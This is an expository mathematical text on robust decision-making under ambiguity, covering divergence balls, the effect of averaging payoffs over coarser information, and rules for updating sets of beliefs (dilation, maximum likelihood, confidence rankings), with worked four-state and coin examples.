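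A cap on the likelihood ratio limits the effect of the remote disaster more directly. If the ratio must lie between 0.9 and 2, the one-in-a-million state can become at most twice as likely, and the worst case in the five-state example returns to 4.50. But imposing the cap means assuming that P has the probability of every rare event right to within a factor of two. Someone who adopted the contamination model out of fear that P had missed something has no grounds for that assumption.

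## Restricting beliefs to coarser information

A phi-divergence averages a function of the likelihood ratio, while the contamination divergence takes the ratio's largest shortfall below 1. Baik and Hwang prove their results for both divergences using only five shared properties. In the list, E is any sub-sigma-algebra, and Q_E and P_E are the restrictions of Q and P to the events in E.

1. D(P‖P) = 0.
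2. If Q ≪ P and dQ/dP is bounded, D(εQ + (1−ε)P‖P) varies continuously as ε goes from 0 to 1.
3. If D(Q‖P) is finite, then Q ≪ P.
4. Monotonicity under restriction: D(Q_E‖P_E) ≤ D(Q‖P).
5. Sufficiency: D(Q_E‖P_E) = D(Q‖P) if restricting to E leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged, except on an event of P-probability zero.

The first two properties ensure that a ball of positive radius contains beliefs other than P, because mixing a little of Q into P changes P only a little. The extended-valued phi that generated the contamination model violates continuity, since its divergence jumps from 0 to infinity as ε grows. The contamination divergence is continuous because its value for the mixture is ε times its value for Q. Both divergences define the same ball, so the results hold for the contamination model.

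The argument relies mainly on monotonicity and sufficiency. Monotonicity means that someone with less detailed information is no better at telling Q from P. Sufficiency means that if the likelihood ratio of Q to P is constant on each cell of the coarser partition, losing the details inside the cells makes Q no harder to tell from P, because those details give no evidence about which of the two is right. Both kinds of divergence satisfy sufficiency because each depends only on the likelihood ratio and its distribution under P.

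### Why restriction never raises the divergence

The likelihood ratio of Q_E to P_E is the conditional expectation L̄ = E_P[L | E], where L = dQ/dP. This is because L̄ depends only on information in E and, by the definition of conditional expectation, has the same P-integral as L over any event A in E, which is Q(A). In the four-state example, Q has ratios 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, so the ratio on the cell {1,2} is 1.4, the average of 1.6 and 1.2.

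For a phi-divergence, Jensen's inequality applied within each cell gives phi(L̄) ≤ E_P[phi(L) | E]. Averaging both sides under P,

D(Q_E‖P_E) = E_P[phi(L̄)] ≤ E_P[phi(L)] = D(Q‖P).

The argument for the contamination divergence is even simpler. If the divergence equals d, then L is at least 1 − d almost everywhere. The restricted ratio is an average of values of L, so it is also at least 1 − d almost everywhere, and the restricted divergence is at most d.

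How much the divergence falls depends on the partition:

| Divergence of Q from P | All four states | Cells {1,2}, {3,4} | Cells {1,4}, {2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.106 | 0.082 | 0 |
| Reverse Kullback-Leibler | 0.122 | 0.087 | 0 |
| Chi-squared | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Total variation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Contamination | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

In the last column, P and Q both assign probability 0.5 to each cell, so nobody who sees only these cells could tell the two beliefs apart.

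For phi-divergences, *Strong data processing inequalities and Φ-Sobolev inequalities for discrete channels* (2014) gives an exact formula for the loss as the average, over the cells, of the likelihood ratio's variation within each cell, as measured by phi. For chi-squared, this is the usual split of variance into between-group and within-group parts. The ratios 1.6 and 1.2 have variance 0.04 around their mean, as do 0.8 and 0.4, so the loss is 0.04, and adding it to the coarse divergence of 0.16 gives the full divergence of 0.2. Total variation loses nothing on {1,2}, {3,4} because its phi is linear on each side of 1, and neither cell has ratios on both sides.

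Decision theory also explains why coarsening cannot increase a phi-divergence. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) describes a correspondence under which every phi-divergence between two distributions equals the drop in expected loss from seeing data before acting, for some loss function and some prior over the two. Coarser data cannot reduce the loss by more than finer data, since anyone with the finer data could ignore the extra detail. Suppose a state is drawn from P or Q with equal chance, and someone has to guess which. A blind guess is wrong half the time. Seeing the state lowers the error rate to 40%, and so does seeing only whether it lies in {1,2} or {3,4}, which is why the total variation entry stays at 0.2.

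Monotonicity is a case of what statisticians call the data-processing inequality. In the words of *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017), transforming the data "can only reduce the ability to distinguish between two probability distributions". The inequality also covers transformations that add noise. *On Dependence Measures Based on f-Divergence and Φ-Entropy* (2025) studies the smallest number c for which the divergence after a transformation is always at most c times the original. For a partition with at least two possible cells, c is 1, because some beliefs keep all of their divergence from the reference belief. If someone instead hears which of two equally likely cells occurred from a source that is wrong 10% of the time, c is 0.64 for the chi-squared divergence, and the 0.16 in the table falls to 0.102.

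### The coarse belief inside the ball

Restricting Q to E leaves probabilities for the cells but none for the states inside them. To evaluate the original payoff we need a belief on all the states, so we use the coarse belief Q̄, whose likelihood ratio is L̄. Q̄ gives each cell the same probability as Q does and divides it among the cell's states in proportion to their probabilities under P. For example, if Q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and the cells are {1,2} and {3,4}, then Q̄ = (0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15).

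If Q is in the ball, so is Q̄:

D(Q̄‖P) = D(Q̄_E‖P_E) = D(Q_E‖P_E) ≤ D(Q‖P) ≤ η.

The first step follows from sufficiency, since the ratio of Q̄ to the reference belief is constant on each cell. The second holds because Q̄ and Q agree on every event in E, and the third follows from monotonicity.

### Averaging a payoff raises its worst case

Let π be a bounded payoff and π̄ = E_P[π | E] its average over the cells, with P supplying the weights. Baik and Hwang prove that

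lowest E_Q[π̄] over the ball = lowest E_Q[π] over the coarse beliefs in the ball ≥ lowest E_Q[π] over the ball.

The inequality is immediate, because a minimum over fewer beliefs cannot be lower. (With infinitely many states "lowest" means the infimum.) The equality rests on moving the conditional expectation from the payoff to the likelihood ratio:

E_Q[π̄] = E_P[π̄L] = E_P[π̄L̄] = E_P[πL̄] = E_Q̄[π].

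We can replace L by L̄ in the second step because π̄ is constant on each cell, and π̄ by π in the third because L̄ is too. So the averaged payoff has the same value under Q as the original payoff has under Q̄. In the example, both values are 3.8. As Q ranges over the ball, Q̄ ranges over exactly the coarse beliefs in the ball, since Q̄ = Q whenever Q is coarse.

Researchers who study risk measures call the same property dilatation monotonicity. *On the extension property of dilatation monotone risk measures* (2020) uses the same exchange between payoff and density in its duality proofs.

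The example confirms the result for four balls of radius 0.1. Averaging turns the payoffs 0, 4, 6, 10 into 2, 2, 8, 8.

| Ball | Worst case before averaging | Worst coarse belief | Worst case after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 4.50 | (0.275, 0.275, 0.225, 0.225) | 4.70 |
| Total variation | 4.00 | (0.300, 0.300, 0.200, 0.200) | 4.40 |
| Chi-squared | 3.86 | (0.329, 0.329, 0.171, 0.171) | 4.05 |
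| Kullback-Leibler | 3.40 | (0.360, 0.360, 0.140, 0.140) | 3.68 |

The expected payoff under P is still 5 when states 1 and 2 both pay 2, but a pessimistic belief can no longer lower it by as much. The worst-case belief in the Kullback-Leibler ball gave state 1 a probability of 0.427 and state 2 only 0.256, and shifting probability between these states has no effect once they pay the same amount.

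Averaging over still coarser cells can raise the worst case further but never lowers it, because averaging the finer average gives the coarser one. With a single cell containing every state, the payoff is a constant 5, so the worst case is also 5. When neither of two partitions refines the other, their worst cases have no such order in general. The partition {1,4}, {2,3} also gives a constant 5, although it has as many cells as {1,2}, {3,4}.

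The weights must come from P. If we average with the weights of Q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) instead, the payoffs become about 1.71 and 7.33, their mean under P drops to 4.52, and the worst case in the contamination model falls from 4.50 to 4.24. A seller who wants to offer someone a smoother payoff without lowering its worst case must therefore take the weights from the belief at the centre of that person's set. Baik and Hwang's sellers can do this because their own belief is P.

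The same result holds in Hansen and Sargent's softer version, which penalises distant beliefs instead of excluding them. The person minimises E_Q[π] + θD(Q‖P) over Q. The expectation of π under Q̄ equals that of π̄ under Q, and replacing Q by Q̄ cannot raise the penalty, so averaging never lowers the value. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence and θ = 8, averaging raises the value of the option from 4.20 to 4.45.

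### The lowest probability of a single event

Suppose the payoff is 1 if an event A occurs and 0 otherwise, with P(A) = p strictly between 0 and 1. Let E be generated by A alone, so that its cells are A and its complement. The payoff is constant on each cell, so averaging does not change it. By the equality above, its worst case over the whole ball is therefore the same as its worst case over coarse beliefs. A coarse belief is determined by the probability q that it assigns to A. Its likelihood ratio is q/p on A and (1 − q)/(1 − p) elsewhere, as in the earlier calculation for rare events, but this argument covers every divergence with the five properties.

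The lowest probability of A is therefore the smallest q for which this two-valued ratio stays within the radius. The coarse beliefs with q below p are mixtures of P with the belief that rules out A, so by the continuity property their divergence varies continuously with q. The values of q that satisfy the constraint then form a closed set, which ensures that a smallest q exists. So even a total variation ball on an infinite state space has a worst-case belief for every bet on an event, though it may have none for other payoffs.

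The coarse minimiser may not be the only one. In the contamination model with η = 0.1, the coarse belief (0.275, 0.275, 0.225, 0.225) and the belief (0.325, 0.225, 0.225, 0.225) both give {3,4} its lowest probability, 0.45. When phi is strictly convex, the minimiser is unique, provided that the lowest probability is above zero.

For an event with reference probability 0.5 and a radius of 0.1, the lowest probabilities are 0.45 for contamination, 0.40 for total variation, 0.342 for chi-squared and 0.280 for Kullback-Leibler. An option that pays 8 on {3,4} and 2 otherwise has a worst case of 2 + 6q, where q is the lowest probability of {3,4}, so these values reproduce the last column of the table above.

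These numbers also bound the worst case of more complicated payoffs. A corollary in *Fano's inequality for random variables* applies the data-processing inequality to the expectation of any variable between 0 and 1. The proof uses an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and the event that it falls below the payoff. Under each belief, the probability of this event equals the expected payoff, and including the extra number doesn't change the divergence between beliefs. So a payoff between 0 and 1 with mean m under P has a worst case no lower than that of a bet on an event of probability m.

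The option that pays 0, 4, 6 and 10 is ten times a payoff with mean 0.5, so its worst-case values in the four balls are at least 4.5, 4.0, 3.42 and 2.80. For contamination and total variation, the worst-case values equal these bounds. The other two are 3.86 and 3.40, above their bounds, because in those balls paying 4 and 6 in the middle states gives a higher worst case than the 0 and 10 of an all-or-nothing bet.

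### Moving the likelihood ratios around

A second route to the averaging result starts from a symmetry of these sets, their rearrangement invariance. On any state space, Q′ is a rearrangement of Q if their likelihood ratios have the same distribution under P, meaning that

P(dQ′/dP ≤ c) = P(dQ/dP ≤ c) for every c ≥ 0.

With four equally likely states, the rearrangements of Q are the 24 ways of assigning its probabilities to the states. Phi-divergence balls and the contamination model contain every rearrangement of their members, because moving the likelihood ratios among equally likely states leaves an average and an essential supremum unchanged.

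Probabilistic sophistication is the economists' term for the matching indifference between options with the same distribution of payoffs. *Probabilistic Sophistication and Variational Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) describes it as caring only about the probabilities of events, not the events themselves. The equivalence mentioned earlier comes from *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2006). One direction is easy to see when the states are equally likely. Two options with the same distribution are then permutations of each other, and permuting the payoffs has the same effect as permuting the beliefs, which leaves the set unchanged.

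Swapping the payoffs (0, 4, 6, 10) within each cell of {1,2}, {3,4} gives (4, 0, 10, 6). A person with a rearrangement-invariant set values both equally. By uncertainty aversion, the equal mixture of the two, (2, 2, 8, 8), is worth at least as much as either, so the averaging result follows without using coarse beliefs.

*Risk measures with the CxLS property* (2014) proves the atomless version in a similar way. It compares a payoff with its overall mean by averaging many independent copies of the payoff. Each copy has the same value, so their average has at least that value, and by the law of large numbers the average approaches the mean. A continuity condition ensures that the inequality still holds in the limit. The same argument works inside each cell.

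Rearrangement invariance also implies preferences between payoffs that are not related by averaging. One payoff second-order stochastically dominates another if every expected-utility maximiser with belief P and an increasing, concave utility function likes it at least as well. A conditional expectation always dominates the payoff it came from, but other payoffs can dominate it too. For example, (0, 4, 6, 10) dominates (0, 0, 10, 10), but averaging the second payoff over a partition of the four states cannot produce the first. Mixing 60% of (0, 0, 10, 10) with 40% of (0, 10, 0, 10) does produce it. These two payoffs have the same distribution, so any person with a rearrangement-invariant set values the mixture at least as highly as (0, 0, 10, 10). In the Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.1, the worst-case expected payoff is 3.40 for the mixture and 2.80 for (0, 0, 10, 10). In the contamination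 model both are 4.5, so the preference need not be strict.

Baik and Hwang note that the averaging theorem extends to second-order dominance in general under slightly stronger assumptions than their five properties. *Monetary Risk Measures* (2020) identifies what a risk measure needs to respect this dominance: dependence on the distribution alone, a continuity condition, and a weak form of convexity for identically distributed payoffs. Convex functionals meet the last requirement automatically. *Law-invariant functionals on general spaces of random variables* (2018) shows that, given a continuity condition, a convex functional depends only on the distribution exactly when it respects the convex order. This order compares payoffs with the same mean, and *A unifying perspective on the collapse to the mean for law-invariant functionals* (2026) defines it by requiring that the more dispersed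 payoff have the higher expectation under every convex function. The negative of a worst-case expectation is a convex functional, so on an atomless space probabilistic sophistication is equivalent to aversion to dispersion under P.

When state probabilities are unequal, however, symmetry can hold trivially. If P = (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), no two different events have the same probability, so the only rearrangement of a belief is the belief itself. The set containing only (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) is then rearrangement invariant, but averaging the payoffs 3, 0, 0 over the first two states under P gives 1, 1, 0 and lowers their value from 0.6 to 0.3. The proof through coarse beliefs avoids this problem because monotonicity and sufficiency hold on any state space.

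### When some facts are known

If a person knows the probability of even one non-trivial event, so that all beliefs in their set agree on it, then a rearrangement-invariant set can contain only P. Suppose P makes four states equally likely, and every belief in the set gives {1,2} the same probability. Permuting the states shows that every other pair has that probability too. Since {1,2} and {1,3} differ only in states 2 and 3, those two states must be equally likely. The same argument applies to all four states, so every belief equals P. Strzalecki proves this for any atomless P, extending a 2002 result of Massimo Marinacci, and also restates the assumption in terms of behaviour. All beliefs agree on an event's probability exactly when the independence axiom of expected utility holds for bets on that event. A probabilistically sophisticated maxmin chooser who satisfies the axiom for even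 one non-trivial event therefore satisfies it everywhere.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilistic sophistication, second order stochastic dominance, and uncertainty aversion*, describe this as a fundamental tension, and it extends to second-order dominance. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, a bet that pays 1 on red has a worst-case expected payoff of 1/3. Averaged over red and black under the uniform P, the bet pays 1/2 on either colour, and its worst-case expected payoff falls to 1/6 because the urn may hold no black balls. The averaging has moved part of the payoff from red, whose probability is known, to black, whose probability is unknown.

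Part of the theorem still holds. A coarse belief agrees with the original belief on every event in E, so if E contains the events with known probabilities, the coarse belief also gives them those probabilities and stays in the set. In the urn, averaging over black and yellow while keeping red separate cannot lower the worst case of any bet, and it raises the worst case of the bet on black from 0 to 1/3.

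Knowing that two things are independent is harder to handle, because it doesn't fix the probability of any particular event. Consider two coins that are fair and independent under P. A person is sure they are independent but allows each coin's chance of heads to be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Under P, a bet that the coins match and a bet that the first coin lands heads each have a 1/2 chance of winning. In the worst case, the matching bet's chance falls to 0.48, when one coin has a 0.4 chance of heads and the other 0.6, while the bet on heads falls to 0.40. The person is therefore not probabilistically sophisticated.

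Let E record only whether both coins landed heads. Averaging turns the bet on a match into a bet that pays 1 for two heads and 1/3 for anything else. The probability of two heads can be as low as 0.16, so the worst-case expected payoff is 1/3 + (2/3) × 0.16 = 0.44, down from 0.48 before averaging. This worst case occurs when each coin has a 0.4 chance of heads. The coarse version of that belief gives two heads a probability of 0.16 and each of the other three outcomes 0.28. It lies outside the set because the coins are no longer independent.

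Averaging remains safe if E describes each coin separately, because the coarse likelihood ratio is then a product of one factor per coin. The problem also arises in Baik and Hwang, where sellers know that the bidders' valuations are independent. In their illustration, only 8 of the 24 rearrangements of a typical independent belief on two binary valuations are independent. They require a set to contain only the rearrangements that preserve independence. This is enough for their comparisons between auctions, but it does not make averaging over arbitrary events safe.

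### Balls based on transport distance

Robust optimisation also uses balls that depend on how far apart the states are. The Wasserstein-1 distance between two beliefs is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where moving probability m over a distance d takes work md. Moving probability to a neighbouring state therefore takes less work than moving the same probability across the whole space. A phi-divergence does not depend on the distance between states.

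Let P be uniform on [0,1], let the payoff equal the state x, and take a Wasserstein-1 ball of radius 0.02. Lowering the expected payoff by some amount requires at least that much work (probability mass times distance moved), so the worst case is 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48. Now replace the payoff with its average on each half of the interval, which is 0.25 up to 1/2 and 0.75 above it. Moving mass from just above 1/2 down to 1/2 lowers the expected payoff with the least work. Moving a mass m covers an average distance of m/2, which takes work m²/2. The radius therefore allows m = 0.2, and each unit of mass moved lowers the expected payoff by 0.5. The worst case is now 0.40, so averaging has increased the loss from 0.02 to 0.1.

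The belief that causes the problem gives the lower half a probability of 0.7. Its coarse version spreads that 0.7 evenly over the lower half and the remaining 0.3 evenly over the upper half, which takes work of 0.1, five times the radius. If we measure the distance on the two cells by the least work that produces probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, monotonicity holds by construction. But sufficiency fails, because that least work is 0.02 while the coarse belief is at a distance of 0.1, even though its likelihood ratio is constant on each cell.

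Shrinking the ball sharpens the contrast, because the loss after averaging is proportional to the square root of the radius. At a radius of 0.0002, the loss is 0.0002 before averaging and 0.01 after it. This is reasonable if the person worries that P puts states slightly in the wrong place, for example because of an imprecise measurement. Such errors barely affect a payoff that changes gradually, but averaging over the two halves replaces it with one that drops by 0.5 at a single point.

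## Updating the set after an event is learned

Suppose someone learns which cell of a partition occurred and updates the ambiguity set prior by prior. The event they learn, E, has probability p under P, with 0 < p < 1. The updated set contains Q(·|E) for every Q in the old set with Q(E) > 0.

For the contamination model and for the total variation, Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared balls, the updated set has the same form as the old one. Its centre is P(·|E), and its radius is larger than η.

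### The new radius

A belief R on E belongs to the updated set if conditioning some Q in the old set on E gives R. Such a Q gives E some probability q and divides q among the states in E in proportion to R. The remaining 1 − q can go anywhere outside E, but spreading it in proportion to P minimizes the divergence, because uneven likelihood ratios can only raise it. If r is the likelihood ratio of R to P(·|E) and p = P(E), the likelihood ratio of this Q to P is qr/p on E and (1 − q)/(1 − p) elsewhere. R is therefore in the updated set if some choice of q gives a divergence of at most η.

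In the contamination model, both ratios must be at least 1 − η. Outside E, this caps q at η + (1 − η)p. On E, it requires r ≥ (1 − η)p/q, which is easiest to satisfy when q is at its cap. The result is a floor of 1 − η' on r, with

η' = η/(η + (1 − η)p).

The updated weight η' is also the probability Bayes' rule gives that E came from the contaminating distribution instead of P, if that distribution had prior weight η and assigned E probability 1. Kato, Nishimura and Ozaki (2019), in *Sequential ε-Contamination with Learning*, use the same formula and credit it to Nishimura and Ozaki's 2017 book. *Optimal Transport for ε-Contaminated Credal Sets* (2024) gives an equivalent formula for the lowest conditional probability of an event A: (1 − η)P(A∩E)/((1 − η)p + η), which equals (1 − η')P(A|E).

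For total variation, the best choice is q = p. The probabilities outside E are then unchanged, and the distance between Q and P is p times the distance between R and P(·|E). If we raise q above p, the complement of E loses q − p, and the extra probability on E reduces the shortfalls there by at most the same amount, so the distance cannot fall. Lowering q cannot reduce the distance either, by the same argument with gains and losses swapped. Hence η' = η/p. The reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence gives the same best q and new radius.

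The Kullback-Leibler divergence splits into one part for the probability of E and another for the beliefs within E. With d for the divergence of R from P(·|E),

D(Q‖P) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) + qd.

Minimizing this over q is the penalised problem solved earlier by exponential tilting, with θ = 1 and a payoff of d on E and 0 elsewhere. The minimum is −log(1 − p + p·exp(−d)). It is at most η exactly when d ≤ η', where

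exp(−η') = (exp(−η) − (1 − p))/p.

For chi-squared, again writing d for the divergence of R from P(·|E),

1 + D(Q‖P) = q²(1 + d)/p + (1 − q)²/(1 − p).

The minimum over q is 1/(p/(1 + d) + 1 − p). Setting this minimum equal to 1 + η and solving for d gives d = η' = p/(1/(1 + η) − (1 − p)) − 1.

| Set | New radius if η = 0.1 and p = 0.5 | Q(E) for the beliefs that reach the new boundary |
|---|---|---|
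| Contamination | 0.182 | 0.550 |
| Total variation | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.211 | 0.447 |
| Chi-squared | 0.222 | 0.450 |

As the last column shows, the most extreme updated beliefs in the contamination model come from priors that give E a higher probability than P does. In the Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared balls, they come from priors that give E a lower probability, because differing from P on probabilities conditional on E adds less to the divergence when q, the prior's probability of E, is small.

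In the four-state example, suppose the person learns {1,2}, where the option pays 0 or 4. The expected payoff under P(·|E) is 2. The worst-case expected payoff is 1.64 for contamination, 1.20 for total variation, 1.06 for chi-squared and 0.75 for Kullback-Leibler. The Kullback-Leibler figure comes from the prior (0.364, 0.084, 0.276, 0.276), which lies on the edge of the ball. Bayes' rule updates this prior to (0.813, 0.187) on states 1 and 2.

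Some phi-divergence balls change form when updated. The function (t − 1) log t gives the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences of Q from P and of P from Q. In the calculation above, the first is weighted by q within E and the second by p. The best q generally differs from p, so the updated set bounds an unequally weighted sum of the two divergences. On a rich enough state space, this set is not a ball of the original kind.

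### After a surprise

The less likely E was, the more the set grows. The table shows the range of probabilities for an event A with P(A) = P(A|E) = 1/2, when η = 0.1.

| | Contamination | Total variation | Chi-squared | Kullback-Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 0.45–0.55 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.34–0.66 | 0.28–0.72 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.41–0.59 | 0.30–0.70 | 0.26–0.74 | 0.19–0.81 |
| p = 0.2 | 0.32–0.68 | 0–1 | 0.04–0.96 | 0.01–0.99 |
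| p = 0.1 | 0.24–0.76 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| p = 0.01 | 0.04–0.96 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |

If p is small enough, three of the sets give complete ignorance, so the worst case of any option is its lowest payoff on E. This happens when p ≤ η for total variation, p ≤ 1 − exp(−η) for Kullback-Leibler, and p ≤ η/(1 + η) for chi-squared. At η = 0.1, the three thresholds are 0.1, about 0.095 and about 0.091.

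They are also the points at which the ball first contains a belief that rules E out. Under such a belief, probabilities conditional on E are undefined. If the belief lies inside the ball, we can mix in a tiny share of almost any distribution R on E without leaving the ball, and updating on E then leaves only R. The contamination model never contains such a belief, because every belief in it gives E a probability of at least (1 − η)p. The reverse Kullback-Leibler ball doesn't either, because it excludes every belief that rules out a possible event. The difference can be slight in practice, as the contamination range of 0.04 to 0.96 in the last row suggests.

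People often learn events this unlikely, because any detailed record of what happened has a low probability. Suppose P describes five independent tosses of a fair coin, and the ambiguity set is a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.1 around it. Every sequence of four results has probability 1/16 under P, which is below 0.095. So after seeing any four results, the person regards every probability of heads on the fifth toss as possible. Under the contamination model, η' is 0.64 after four tosses, and the probability of heads on the next toss ranges from 0.18 to 0.82. After ten tosses of a longer series, that probability ranges from 0.004 to 0.996.

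Kato and colleagues prove this for the contamination model in general. If P treats the observations as independent draws from one distribution, each new observation strictly enlarges the set of beliefs about the next one. They describe this as learning, which is odd because the person is less sure after a thousand tosses than before the first. The problem is that the set includes beliefs that don't treat the coin as having a fixed, unknown bias. Under some of these, the first four tosses come out as they did and the fifth is certain to be tails, and the data provide no evidence against them. A person who thinks that the coin behaves the same way on every toss has to build that assumption into the set, for example by starting from a set of possible biases.

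### Dilation

Let A and E be independent under P, each with probability 1/2. In the contamination model with η = 0.1, the probability of A initially ranges from 0.45 to 0.55. After the person learns whether E occurred, the range is 0.41 to 0.59 in either case. The person therefore knows in advance that learning whether E occurred will make A's probability less precise.

Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman made the first systematic study of this effect, called dilation, in 1993, and extended it with Timothy Herron in 1997. A partition dilates A if, in every cell, the updated range contains the original one. The dilation is strict if the updated range extends further at both ends. In this example, A dilates under every set in the table, because independence leaves the centre at 1/2 while the radius grows.

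Dilation does not require independence under P. In the contamination example, it occurs whenever P(A|E) lies between 0.45 and 0.55. If P(A|E) is 0.7, the range for the probability of A becomes 0.57 to 0.75 after E and 0.25 to 0.43 otherwise. Both ranges are wider than before, but they do not overlap, so the person has learned something about A despite losing precision. Pelessoni and Vicig study dilation in a family that covers both contamination and total variation. In this family, the lowest probability of A is a linear function of P(A), cut off at zero where necessary.

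Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out the conflict with a familiar result of Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good, by which free information is worth having before a decision. Suppose that a ticket paying 1 if A occurs costs 0.43. Before the news, the person values it at 0.45 and would buy it. After the news, its value is 0.41 either way, and they would refuse. Someone who foresees this would pay up to 0.02 to buy the ticket without hearing about E. (Such reversals of plans are the business of the next section.)

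Critics conclude that the updating is irrational. A favourite example uses two coins, the first fair and the second of unknown bias. The chance that the two results match is exactly 1/2, whatever the bias. After the first coin lands heads, a match requires heads on the second, and the chance can be anything from 0 to 1. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) objects that the first toss does not seem to have changed what we know about a match, and treats dilation as one of two well-known faults of updating sets of probabilities. (Its other complaint, belief inertia, concerns people who start with complete ignorance and never leave it.)

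Defenders can answer that the first toss does bear on a match, but in an unknown direction. Seeing heads makes a match more likely if the second coin favours heads and less likely if it favours tails. Before the toss these two possibilities cancel. A set would not dilate if A and E were independent under every belief Q in it, since Q(A|E) would then equal Q(A). A and E are independent under the centre of the contamination set, but the set also contains beliefs under which they are strongly related, such as the one that puts all the contamination on A∩E and raises A's probability to 0.59 after E.

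I think Ellsberg's urn makes the defence more persuasive than the argument about hidden dependence does on its own. When a fair coin decides whether a bet is on black or on yellow, it hedges between the two colours, and the chance of winning is exactly 1/3. Once the coin has landed and the bet is known to be on black, the hedge is gone and the chance of winning is the chance of black, which lies anywhere between 0 and 2/3. It would be strange to insist on 1/3 at that point merely because it was right before the coin landed.

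Another reply is that a wider range for one event need not mean more disagreement overall. *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* measures disagreement as the total variation distance between members of the set. In the example of the two coins, beliefs with biases 0 and 1 are a distance of 1 apart both before and after the first toss, even though the range for a match widens from a single point to [0, 1]. This reply does not help the contamination model, because its members can be up to η apart before the news and up to η' apart after it, so their disagreement does grow.

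None of this helps a person who is sure that E is independent of A but still uses a ball around P. Bayes' rule is applied correctly in that case, but the set is wrong. Requiring independence under every belief in the set would fix it, but the set would lose convexity and some of the averaging results from the previous section would no longer hold.

### Keeping only the beliefs that expected the event

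A person might first discard the beliefs that predicted badly and update only the rest. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) defines maximum-likelihood rules that do this for sets of priors. In the simplest version, the person keeps only the beliefs that give E its highest probability in the set, then applies Bayes' rule to them. Berger and Berliner use the same idea when they select a contaminated prior from data.

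In the contamination model, updating only the beliefs with the highest Q(E) produces the same set as updating all of them. These beliefs are the ones whose R gives E probability 1. Gilboa and Schmeidler also show that, for people whom both the maxmin model and the theory of capacities describe, this maximum-likelihood approach coincides with the Dempster-Shafer rule, a Bayesian rule for capacities. The result applies to the contamination model because it belongs to both theories.

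Maximum likelihood updating removes all ambiguity from a Kullback-Leibler ball when η < −log p, where p = P(E). Under this condition, a unique belief maximizes Q(E). It raises the probability of every state in E by the same factor, so Bayes' rule turns it into P(·|E). The same holds for a chi-squared ball with η < 1/p − 1. At a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.1, the condition holds for every p below 0.905, so even learning that an event with a 90% chance has happened removes all ambiguity. For an event with p = 0.05, updating every belief gives complete ignorance and maximum likelihood gives a single probability distribution, and neither result seems right.

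Total variation falls in between. The highest possible Q(E) is p + η, provided that this is at most 1. A belief reaches it by moving probability η from outside E into E, where it can be distributed in any way. After updating, these beliefs form a contamination set around P(·|E) with weight η/(p + η). At η = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the weight is 0.167 and A's range is 0.42 to 0.58, compared with 0.30 to 0.70 when the person updates every belief.

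The opposite extreme is to keep only the beliefs that gave E its lowest probability. *Optimal Transport for ε-Contaminated Credal Sets* mainly uses geometric conditioning, which divides the lowest probability of A∩E by the lowest probability of E. In the contamination model this gives (1 − η)P(A∩E)/((1 − η)p), which is P(A|E). Geometric conditioning therefore shrinks the set to a point, while maximum likelihood leaves it fully ambiguous.

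Which rule to adopt depends partly on how choices before and after the news should be related. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* gives a decision-theoretic axiomatisation of updating every prior, and compares it with Gilboa and Schmeidler's. When every prior is updated, if an option is worth x after learning E, then an option with the same payoffs on E and a payoff of x elsewhere is also worth x before the news. For the contamination set, the option paying 0 in state 1 and 4 in state 2 is worth 1.64 after learning {1,2}, and the payoffs 0, 4, 1.64, 1.64 are worth 1.64 beforehand. Maximum likelihood does not satisfy this condition with a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.1. The option is then worth 2 after the news, but the payoffs 0, 4, 2, 2 are worth only 1.37 beforehand.

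Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, allows rules that range from prior-by-prior updating, where the set isn't shrunk before updating, to maximum likelihood updating, where only the beliefs that maximize Q(E) are kept. In between, the person shrinks the set part of the way towards those beliefs and updates the ones that remain. For the Kullback-Leibler ball with η = 0.1 and p = 0.5, shrinking halfway gives A a range of about 0.37 to 0.63. For the contamination model, every degree of shrinking gives the same answer, because the beliefs that determine A's range are never discarded.

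*Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* models a person who has a set of plausible priors but initially ranks options by a single benchmark prior. When news arrives, they replace the benchmark with a plausible prior chosen by maximum likelihood and apply Bayes' rule to it. The set therefore affects how their beliefs change but not their initial choices.

### Different standards for different levels of confidence

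Both main rules do badly when someone starts from complete ignorance. Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, gives the example of a venture capitalist who has no idea how often an entirely new drug works. Suppose that 75 of 100 patients recover. If every cure rate was possible before the trial, updating each belief in the set leaves every rate possible, since a belief that is certain of a rate of 0.2 stays certain of it. Maximum likelihood leaves only a rate of exactly 0.75.

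Hill replaces the single set with a nested family of sets, called a confidence ranking. Larger sets support fewer conclusions, and the person holds those conclusions with more confidence. Each set C has a probability threshold, and larger sets have lower thresholds. When the person learns E, they drop from C every belief that gave E a probability below the threshold, and apply Bayes' rule to the rest. If no beliefs remain in C, they drop C from the ranking.

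In the drug trial, if all three levels start with complete ignorance about the cure rate, and the thresholds for the event of 75 recoveries are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001, the next patient's probability of recovery lies between about 0.70 and 0.80, 0.65 and 0.83, or 0.61 and 0.86, respectively. (Strictly, this requires three versions of the rule, because a ranking allows only one threshold per set.) These ranges resemble confidence intervals, and Hill compares the thresholds to significance levels in hypothesis testing.

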